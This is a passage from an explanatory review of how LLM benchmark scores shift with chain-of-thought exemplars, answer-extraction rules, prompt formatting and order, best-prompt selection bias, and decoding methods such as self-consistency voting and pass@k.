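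These were only four tasks, and fairly easy ones. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, ran a similar test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave Codex three exemplars per task, with logically invalid steps but correct final answers. One exemplar evaluates the expression "not (not not True)". The invalid solution claims that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". It then applies the same rule again to reach "False", which happens to be correct. A model that had learned this rule would get "not not True" wrong.

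On average, exemplars with valid reasoning did best, those with invalid reasoning did almost as well, and those with only answers did worst, although the order varied a lot between tasks. Codex almost always produced an answer in all three conditions, so missing answers cannot explain the difference. Schaeffer's team also found that the published exemplars for three of the tasks already contained mistakes, such as −61 × −3 = 123.

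The edits left much of each exemplar intact. The "not not True" solution still includes the instruction to think step by step, lists the order of operations and simplifies the expression in stages. The experiment therefore shows that Codex did not need valid steps, but not that the exemplars' content had no effect. For these older models, the pattern account fits most of the results, but not those from the sports task.

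### Correct answers that a program misreads

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a fault in how two common open-source evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, score GSM8K. Both typically take the last number in the output as the answer. Many prompts, including the one Cheng's team used, tell the model to put its answer inside `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that the MATH benchmark uses. The model may then write more text after the box, and if that text contains a number, the frameworks can score that number instead of the boxed answer.

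Suppose a model answers the cafeteria problem with "The cafeteria has `\boxed{9}` apples, 14 fewer than the original 23." The program takes the last number, 23, compares it with the reference answer of 9 and records a 0. A program that reads the box would record a 1. In a real case from Cheng's tests, the model correctly gave 6 as the speed at which a woman had to walk, but the program extracted 12.

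The solutions in the exemplars stop right after the answer, so a model that imitates them writes no later number that could be mistaken for the answer. Exemplars therefore raised GSM8K scores when the scoring rule took the last number in the output as the answer. Cheng's team first corrected only the zero-shot score, by reading the boxed answer instead, and it rose above all the few-shot scores. That comparison gave zero-shot prompting an unfair advantage, but the team's later comparisons corrected both scores.

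Other extraction rules can distort scores far more. *xFinder* (2024) compares the rules of three evaluation frameworks with xFinder, a language model for extracting answers. These are some of its GSM8K results:

| Model | UltraEval | OpenCompass | LM Eval Harness | xFinder (Llama 3 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.4% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
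| InternLM2 1.8B | 2.4% | 14.0% | 23.9% | 31.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.5% | 6.7% |

An evaluator using only UltraEval's rule would have concluded that Llama 3 was worse at arithmetic than Baichuan2. Extracting answers with a language model does not settle every case either, since a second version of xFinder scored InternLM2 at 26.2% instead of 31.8%.

Some newer scoring programs try several rules in order. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes one that looks for a number after a special marker, then in a box, then after "the answer is", and takes the last number only if those fail. It failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of outputs. This is weak evidence that it extracts the right answers, because the last-number rule finds a number in almost any solution, including the 23 in the cafeteria example.

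Evaluators can also report formatting failures separately or repair them. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) has a separate category for outputs in which the program could find no usable answer. These still count as incorrect, but the category shows how many zeros might reflect the format. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), if an output breaks the format on MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, the software prompts the model to restate its answer in a box without working on the problem again.

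### Exemplars under corrected scoring

With the extraction fault removed, Cheng's team tested whether exemplars improve anything besides the format. The team used the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, greedy decoding, and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and box its answer, so the zero-shot condition was Kojima's method with a format instruction, not direct answering.

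The team chose eight exemplars from each benchmark's training problems in seven ways, including at random, by similarity to the test question, and by the number of steps in the solution. Few-shot scores were usually about the same as zero-shot scores or lower. With Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, the team also varied the number of exemplars. On GSM8K, the best few-shot settings beat zero-shot prompting by about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot settings scored lower than zero-shot prompting.

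Two prompts can get similar scores but fail on different questions. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.1% without exemplars (183 errors) and 86.2% with eight (182 errors), but it missed only 91 questions under both prompts. It solved 93.1% of the problems under at least one prompt. Some of the extra successes may be luck, since the model had two chances at each problem, but neither score alone shows everything the model could solve.

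Cheng's team then replaced parts of the GSM8K exemplars with "xxx", still using the last-number rule. They masked the questions first, then also the solutions except for the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally that phrase. Scores fell at each stage. With only the phrase left, they were still above the uncorrected zero-shot level, and they returned to that level when everything was masked. Because the last-number rule favors outputs that end with the answer, these results fit the format account. They are weak evidence against the reasoning and pattern accounts, since the solutions contain both.

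A more informative test on three Qwen2.5 models replaced half of the words in the exemplar solutions, shuffled all of them, or replaced every one with "xxx". In most settings, accuracy did not fall much. With half of the words replaced, the 72-billion-parameter model did as well as with intact exemplars, or slightly better. A model that depended on the reasoning or its pattern should have done worse. Qwen2.5 7B also put little attention on the exemplars, although a small attention weight does not prove that they had no influence.

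To test whether the standard exemplars were too simple to teach these models anything, the team replaced their solutions with ones written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new exemplars generally worked better than the standard ones but did not consistently beat zero-shot prompting. They beat it in a few cases, such as when Qwen2.5 72B received six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH.

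Exemplars did clearly improve three weaker or older models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B), even with corrected scoring. The improvement cannot come from answer extraction, so the written steps must have helped these models reach correct answers. Size alone does not explain why they benefited, because the newer Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without exemplars. Cheng's team suggests that recent models have already seen many step-by-step solutions in training and no longer need them in the prompt. This would reconcile the team's results with those of Wei, whose models had much less of that training.

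### Exemplars and reasoning models

Exemplars can make reasoning models perform worse. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" its reasoning model's performance. It recommends that users describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how exemplars affected accuracy in five smaller open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. To rule out overly simple exemplars as the cause, they used long solutions written by R1. For each test question, they chose the most similar solved problems. On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the drops were 1–5% with one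 exemplar and 4–8% with three. The two DeepSeek models also got worse, although they had been trained on solutions in this style.

Wang's team gives two reasons. Models copied steps from problems that looked similar but had a different structure, and they failed to transfer methods that would have worked. In one case, the exemplar showed how to list the adjacent pairs that a rule forbids. The test question was about choosing chairs from a row without choosing three adjacent ones, so two adjacent chairs were allowed. The model followed the exemplar and wrongly ruled out every adjacent pair.

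Removing the exemplar partway through recovered some of the lost accuracy. The team let the model write its chain of thought with one exemplar in the prompt, then deleted the exemplar before the model wrote its final answer. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-exemplar prompting but lower than with zero-shot prompting. In a longer procedure that worked better, the model compared the exemplar's question with the new one, noted which of the exemplar's methods might apply, and then solved the new question from those notes without seeing the exemplar. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME 2025, and that of the reasoning model o1-mini by 2.7 points. The exemplars contained useful information, but the models used it poorly when it was simply placed in the prompt. The procedure also takes more computation than a single answer, which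 may explain part of the gain.

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion. They gave five exemplars to models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and found large gains. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 and from 42.3% to 79.0% on MATH.

The zero-shot scores look too low to support that conclusion. Without exemplars, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% on AIME and 64.3% on MATH, far above the 32-billion-parameter model. Many zero-shot outputs on MATH contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, the larger model wrote phrases such as "wait" an average of 414 times per question, which suggests that it was stuck in loops. With exemplars, the average fell below three. The exemplars therefore seem to have fixed a malfunction in the output, which fits the format account better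 than the idea that they taught the model how to reason.

The 8-billion-parameter model, whose zero-shot scores look more plausible, did worse with exemplars on four of the six benchmarks. It fell from 78.2% to 69.1% on GSM8K and from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME, though the AIME drop is only four problems out of 30. Ge's team also found that the correct few-shot solutions to MATH problems clustered around 100 tokens of reasoning, and suggested that the models were imitating the exemplars. A reasoning model that copies a short solution doesn't produce the long chain of thought it was trained to use. This may explain part of the harm DeepSeek reported, but not the harm in Wang's tests, where the exemplars were long.

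### Tasks on which strong models still benefit

Cheng's experiments covered only mathematics, where strong models may need exemplars least because their training includes so many solved problems. Exemplars can add more when a task has an unusual format or depends on a convention that the question does not state.

*DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, shows that the same kind of exemplar can help on one task and hurt on another. Three exemplars that gave answers without reasoning lowered scores in mathematics and science compared with zero-shot prompting, probably because the models copied the format and skipped their usual reasoning. On question answering and summarisation, exemplars improved most models' scores, probably by showing what kind of output the test required.

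Logic problems provide a closer comparison with Cheng's results. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested models on ProverQA, in which the model reads a list of facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. It has to write its reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format. The team also tried exemplars with irrelevant facts added and the premises shuffled, while the solutions stayed correct. These are the scores on the hard problems, with greedy decoding:

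| Model | No exemplars | Eight exemplars | Eight with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

Qwen2.5 72B, which gained little or nothing from exemplars in Cheng's mathematics tests, gained 16 points here. An evaluator who relied on Cheng's results and left out the exemplars would have badly underestimated the model. Among the newer models, Qwen3.5 27B gained five points, while Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B lost one or two. Qiu's team switched off Qwen3.5's reasoning mode wherever the software allowed, so the results do not show how exemplars affect it when it reasons at length.

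Part of the gain may come from the answer format. If the scoring program cannot parse the JSON, it takes the first character that looks like an option letter, which could easily be the wrong one. But Qwen2.5 72B was using more than the format, because the distractions lowered its score by almost four points without changing the format of the solutions.

Smaller models can rely on exemplars too much. In a second experiment, Qiu's team gave models 32 labelled sentences and asked whether a new one was positive or negative. The team then reversed the meaning of exemplars, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels so that every exemplar was still correctly labelled. When all 32 were edited, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 98.9% to 66.0%, below its zero-shot score of 98.2%. It scored 95.1% when unrelated factual sentences replaced the edited ones, so the loss came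 mainly from what the edited sentences had in common. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% throughout.

Exemplars can help a reasoning model too. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no exemplars to 91.3% with 30, although DeepSeek states that few-shot prompting consistently hurts R1's performance. The boundary between two neighbouring levels is partly a convention, which a model cannot work out by reasoning for longer. The 30 labelled reviews supply some of that missing information, so the 14.5-point gain does not measure latent capability alone. A test that used invented rules and stated them in full in the prompt would better separate latent capability from new information, because the exemplars could show the model how to apply the rules without adding to them.

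## How much scores change with the wording, choice and order of exemplars

An evaluator writing a few-shot prompt has to choose the exemplar problems, their order, the wording of their reasoning, and the formatting, including labels such as "Q:" and the characters between exemplars. Each of these choices can change the score, even when the model and the test question stay the same.

### Early results with GPT-3 and LaMDA

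In the best-known early result on exemplar order, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the same exemplars in different orders and asked it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, near the best of any system at the time (as cited by Wei and colleagues). One likely cause is that consecutive exemplars with the same label push the model toward that label.

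Solutions to arithmetic problems have no such labels, and order mattered much less there. Across the five orders that Wei's team tried with LaMDA, the GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. (The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average.)

To vary the writing, the team also had two more co-authors write their own solutions to the same eight problems, and the original author wrote a terser set that combined several short sentences into one or two. To vary the problems, the team drew three random sets of eight from GSM8K's training data, with solutions by crowd workers. The table gives LaMDA's scores, including those on SVAMP, another set of word problems.

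| Exemplars | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Original solutions | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% | 99.6% |
| Second author's solutions | 15.5% | 35.2% | 58.2% | 77.5% |
| Third author's solutions | 17.6% | 37.5% | 60.1% | 71.4% |
| Terse solutions | 11.1% | 38.7% | 59.6% | – |
| Random GSM8K problems (three sets) | 12.6–12.7% | 32.8–35.6% | 53.9–60.9% | – |

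Every version beat direct answering, so the benefit of a chain of thought did not depend on one person's writing. The paper describes the margins as large, but one random set gained only about three points on SVAMP. The size of the gain depended heavily on the writer. For the same eight problems, the third author's solutions raised the GSM8K score by 11.1 points and the terse ones raised it by 4.6. The terse style was the worst on GSM8K but the best on SVAMP.

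On the coin task, the effect of exemplar order depended on which solutions the exemplars used. With the original solutions, changing the order hardly affected the score (a standard deviation of 0.3 points), but with the third author's solutions, the standard deviation was 11.1 points. An evaluator who had tested different orders only with the original solutions would have wrongly concluded that order didn't matter for this task.

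### Choice and order in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of exemplar order from the effect of exemplar choice. They put each of ten exemplar sets in the same ten orders and scored all 100 combinations on 500 test questions. They measured the effect of order as the standard deviation of scores across the ten orders of a set, averaged over the sets, and the effect of choice as the standard deviation across the ten sets in a given order, averaged over the orders. They tested 14 open models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano.

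Across models and benchmarks, the average standard deviation of scores was 2.0 points when the order of exemplars changed and 2.3 when the choice of exemplars changed. Ten scores with a standard deviation of 2 points typically span about 6 points from lowest to highest. In mathematics, choice mattered somewhat more than order, with standard deviations of 2.2 for choice and 1.4 for order on GSM8K, and 2.2 and 1.7 on MATH. GPT-5-nano's scores varied no less than those of the older models, with standard deviations of 2.3 for order and 2.0 for choice.

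Some of this variation is noise, since two equally good prompts would rarely get exactly the same score on 500 questions. But another experiment suggests that some orders are better than others. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders, picked the one with the highest score on 1,000 development questions, and tested it on 500 others. It scored well above the average order and close to the best of the 128. But the advantage did not carry over to other benchmarks. The best order for GSM8K did about as well on MATH as a random one, and vice versa.

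The effects are larger on other tasks. *OptiSeq* (2025) tested every order of three exemplars. Accuracy varied by about 12 points when models wrote sequences of software calls and by about 17 when they classified text. The best order differed between models and between individual test questions.

Evaluators have no dependable way to choose good exemplars in advance. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether one exemplar works better than none depends heavily on which one is used. They also selected exemplars that had given good results in many different orders. Performance with these exemplars was steady across orders but worse than with randomly chosen ones.

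### Labels and separators

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the exemplars and their order fixed and changed only the layout. Their program varied capitals, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of answer options, so that "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE" followed by a line break. They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and calculated the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

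Layout can also change which of two models scores higher. In a comparison of the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, if one led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different layout. How well a layout worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so giving both models the same prompt does not make a comparison fair.

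Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed even less. They tried 30 different characters between exemplars, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% | 65.0% |
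| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points. Adding a sentence that named the separator raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. The lower score evidently understated the model's knowledge because the model had to infer the layout.

Such large swings can be avoided. Su's team fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on ordinary instruction data. Its MMLU score then stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% across all 30 separators. These scores are above the 8-billion-parameter model's highest, which suggests that the test setup badly understated the larger model's knowledge.

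The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls as models get larger and after instruction tuning, and that it drops substantially when the prompt goes from no exemplars to one. But in Su's tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's scores varied almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter model's on MMLU, and more on a test of everyday knowledge.

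These layout experiments mostly tested direct answers, and a chain of thought may make the rest of the prompt matter less. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), asking for a chain of thought raised the average score across several models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Automatic searches for better prompts then raised it only to 66.3%.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring

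Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring program instead of the model, for example when the program takes the last number in the output as the answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods explain much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates with different wording and answer formats. They scored the outputs both with conventional automatic methods and with a judge, a language model that compares each answer with the reference answer.

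On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same ranking every time. On GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

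For these multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed more than the scoring. The conventional method compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, whereas the judge read an answer the model had written. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model respond in its usual way. MATH offers a cleaner comparison because both methods scored written answers. Conventional scoring there used careful rules for recognising equivalent expressions. The rankings were equally stable under both methods, with correlations of about 0.96, so a good extraction rule can work as well as a judge.

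A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. Hua's team had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. GPT-4.1-mini was either right every time or wrong every time on 68% of the MATH questions, and Gemma 2 on 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the remaining questions, the result depended on the template, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. Some of the GPQA changes probably come from lucky guesses, since each question has only four options.

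The study did not vary exemplar choice, order or separators, so it does not explain away their effects. Scoring may still explain part of Su's result for GPT-4o. Su's team could not get option probabilities for that model, so it used a rule to extract answers from the text. The team had to replace its first rule because that rule misread answers, and some of the lowest scores may still be extraction failures.

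Judges can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models which of two responses was better, using two equivalent instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate. Choosing the better response is also harder than checking an answer against a reference, a task on which Hua's team got nearly the same results from two different judges.

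Recent reasoning models seem less sensitive to wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts without exemplars. One simply asked for the answer, one described an expert and a step-by-step method, and one demanded only a letter. Across the prompts, the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions changed by less than a point. Their scores had little room to vary because they were about 98%, but the scores of two small models, at around 60%, also changed by less than two points.

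One of those small models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, had seemed very sensitive to the prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, where it scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts. On the larger set, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the 17-point spread on the smaller test was probably mostly chance.

### Picking the best of several prompts

Chance also inflates the score when an evaluator tries several prompts and reports only the best result, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator tests each one on its own random sample of 200 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above their mean. The top-scoring prompt will therefore score about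 65% on average, although it is no better than the others.

Usually some prompts really are better, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that covers this case. Leaving aside any error that all the prompts share, the expected overstatement is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K .$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between prompts, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values, which is 1.54 for $K=10$. With no real differences, $h^2=0$ and the formula gives the 5 points in the example. If the real differences are as large as the noise, $h^2$ is one half and $\sigma$ rises to 4.9 points. The top-scoring prompt then appears about 7.5 points better than the average prompt, and half of that lead is real.

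In practice, evaluators test all the prompts on the same questions, which shrinks the effect. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores tend to rise together, which doesn't favor any one prompt. Only errors that differ between prompts contribute to the overstatement. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same question, using the same questions multiplies the overstatement for equally good prompts by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. If all the prompts succeeded on exactly the same questions, the effect would disappear.

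In real results, the agreement between templates in Hua's MATH answers corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.8, while Cheng's figures for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, with and without exemplars, imply about 0.4. At these values, the best of the ten equal prompts would score about 62% and 64% respectively, compared with 65% if errors were independent. Two prompts are also easier to compare when they are tested on the same questions. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, because this cancels out the difficulty that both prompts share.

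The bias comes from selecting and scoring a prompt on the same data, so scoring the chosen prompt on held-out questions, which played no part in the choice, removes it. The prompt's score on the first set was partly luck, and that luck does not carry over to new questions, so its expected score on them is its true accuracy. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that evaluators need separate questions even though choosing a prompt does not train the model.

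Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for the effect in real prompt searches. They tested 11 open models and two search methods on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scoring the best prompt on the same questions used to select it gave results that were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value.

That gap includes some of the best prompt's real advantage as well as bias. The reference value is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are almost equal, so a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight. Zhang and colleagues also chose a prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, which avoids the bias. The results still differed from the reference by −0.4 to +1.7 points on average.

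### One prompt, the average, the spread or the best

An evaluator who has tested several prompts can report the results in different ways, which answer different questions:

| Reported score | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, chosen in advance | How does the model do in this exact setup? | The prompt may suit the model badly |
| Average over many prompts | How will the model do for people who word their requests differently? | It understates what a skilled user can get |
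| Spread from lowest to highest | How much does the score depend on the prompt? | It grows as the evaluator tries more prompts |
| Best prompt, scored on held-out questions | How well can the model do with the best prompt found so far? | A better prompt may exist |

*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends using the average to measure robustness and each model's best prompt to choose a model for an application. The held-out best is the most useful of the four for testing dangerous capabilities because it comes closest to the maximum in Greenblatt's definition of a capability.

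The average accuracy across prompts can look more precise than it is. Ten prompts on 200 questions produce 2,000 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be correlated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. If each prompt has an accuracy of 60% and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, the standard error of the average is about 3.1 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give 1.1 points.

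Choosing the best prompt on some of the test questions and scoring it on the rest makes the score less precise. Using half of a 200-question test to choose the prompt leaves 100 for scoring, which raises the standard error from 3.5 to 4.9 points. In the experiments in *Order Matters*, about 250 development questions were enough to choose a good exemplar order, and using more brought little improvement.

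## How much scores change with decoding: greedy, voting and repeated sampling

Greedy decoding produces a single output, and its answer may not have the highest total probability. Suppose the first token decides which of three chains of thought the model writes. The first chain has a probability of 0.40 and ends in 7. The other two have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, and both end in 9. Greedy decoding follows the first chain and answers 7 every time, although the total probability of 9 is 0.60. If 9 is correct, the model scores 0 on a question it would get right in most sampled attempts.

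### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the single greedy output with a vote. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample $m$ outputs, so that the chains of thought differ.
3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each output and return the most common one.

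As a formula, the result is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1(a_i=a).$$

The share of samples that end in a given answer estimates that answer's total probability over all the chains that lead to it. In the example above, a vote over 40 samples returns the answer 9 about 87% of the time.

Wang's team used Wei's exemplars, sampled 40 outputs per question and averaged the results over ten runs. These are some of the scores, with greedy decoding first and voting second. In the letter task, the exemplars had two words and the test questions had four.

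| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | CSQA | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% → 7.3% | 10.7% → 15.0% | 51.4% → 55.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% → 27.7% | 51.8% → 75.7% | 57.9% → 63.1% | 8.2% → 8.2% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% → 74.4% | 94.7% → 99.3% | 79.0% → 80.7% | 65.8% → 70.8% |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% → 78.0% | 96.2% → 100.0% | 79.0% → 81.5% | 70.4% → 73.4% |

These models are long out of date, but the results show how much a greedy score can understate a model's capability. PaLM gained 18 points on GSM8K with the same parameters and prompt. One error that was corrected came from a problem in which a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

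Voting brought only small gains on some tasks. PaLM had little room to improve on MultiArith. On CSQA, errors probably often come from missing knowledge, which can lead many samples to the same wrong option. On the letter task, voting did not help the two weaker models. Voting helps only when the correct answer is more common among the samples than any single wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 55%, a large vote will almost always be wrong, so voting does worse than taking a single sample.

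Wang's team also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the output. The table shows PaLM's results.

| Way of choosing the answer | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% | 94.7% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 99.3% | 86.6% | 80.7% |
| Sum of probabilities, adjusted for length | 74.1% | 99.3% | 86.8% | 80.7% |
| Sum of probabilities, unadjusted | 59.9% | 92.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
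| Average of probabilities, adjusted for length | 22.1% | 59.7% | 40.5% | 52.1% |

The length adjustment takes a typical probability per token instead of multiplying all the token probabilities. With it, the outputs had nearly equal weights, so the weighted sum worked like a simple vote. The model's probabilities therefore barely distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones. Without the adjustment, the few most probable outputs dominate, and much of the benefit of voting disappears. The average does worst because it ignores how often an answer occurs, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears 30 times.

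Voting over different prompts helped much less than voting over samples. When Wang's team ran LaMDA greedily on 40 orderings of the exemplars and took a vote, it scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for 40 samples from one prompt. Voting over samples also made the prompt matter less. With "Let's think step by step" and no exemplars, it raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 69.2%, well above the greedy score with eight exemplars. The exemplars' advantage shrank from 13.5 points under greedy decoding to 5.2 under voting, so a large part of their apparent benefit could also come from better decoding.

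On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% when answering directly, 79.1% with chain-of-thought prompting and greedy decoding, and 86.3% with voting over several chains of thought. Chain-of-thought prompting can therefore seem harmful partly because the evaluator looked at only one chain. The comparison with voting is not quite fair to direct answering, which got only one attempt.

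The main drawback of voting is the extra computation, although Wang's team found that five or ten samples usually give most of the gain. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers and option letters are easy to compare, but two correct essays or computer programs will rarely match word for word, so voting on them needs some other test of agreement.

### Repeated sampling and pass@k

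Voting misses abilities that appear only occasionally. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of samples and the same wrong answer in 60%, the vote will be wrong, but the chance that at least one of 40 samples is correct is 98.5%. Pass@k measures this chance for $k$ samples.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Evaluators do not know $p$, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use an unbiased estimator that they credit to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code. The evaluator samples $n\ge k$ attempts at a question, counts the correct ones, $c$, and calculates

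$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and $k=5$, there are 252 possible sets, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt. The estimate is therefore $1-56/252\approx 0.78$. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simple formula would give 0.67. The benchmark score is the average estimate over all questions.

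A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run tests on each candidate program, and an attacker can see whether an exploit works. But if the answer to a mathematics problem is unknown, the user may not recognise the one correct attempt among 99 wrong ones.

A more serious weakness of pass@$k$ is that guessing can raise the score. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random would score $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%, on pass@10. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. When $k$ is large, evaluators need to compare the score with a guessing baseline or check the reasoning too.

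### Reasoning found by changing only the decoding

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) introduced CoT-decoding, which continues from each of several of the most probable first tokens instead of only the top one. In the cafeteria problem, for example, an output that begins with a number gives its answer immediately, while one that begins with "The" can include reasoning steps first. Some continuations contained a chain of thought, although the prompt had no exemplars and no instruction to reason.

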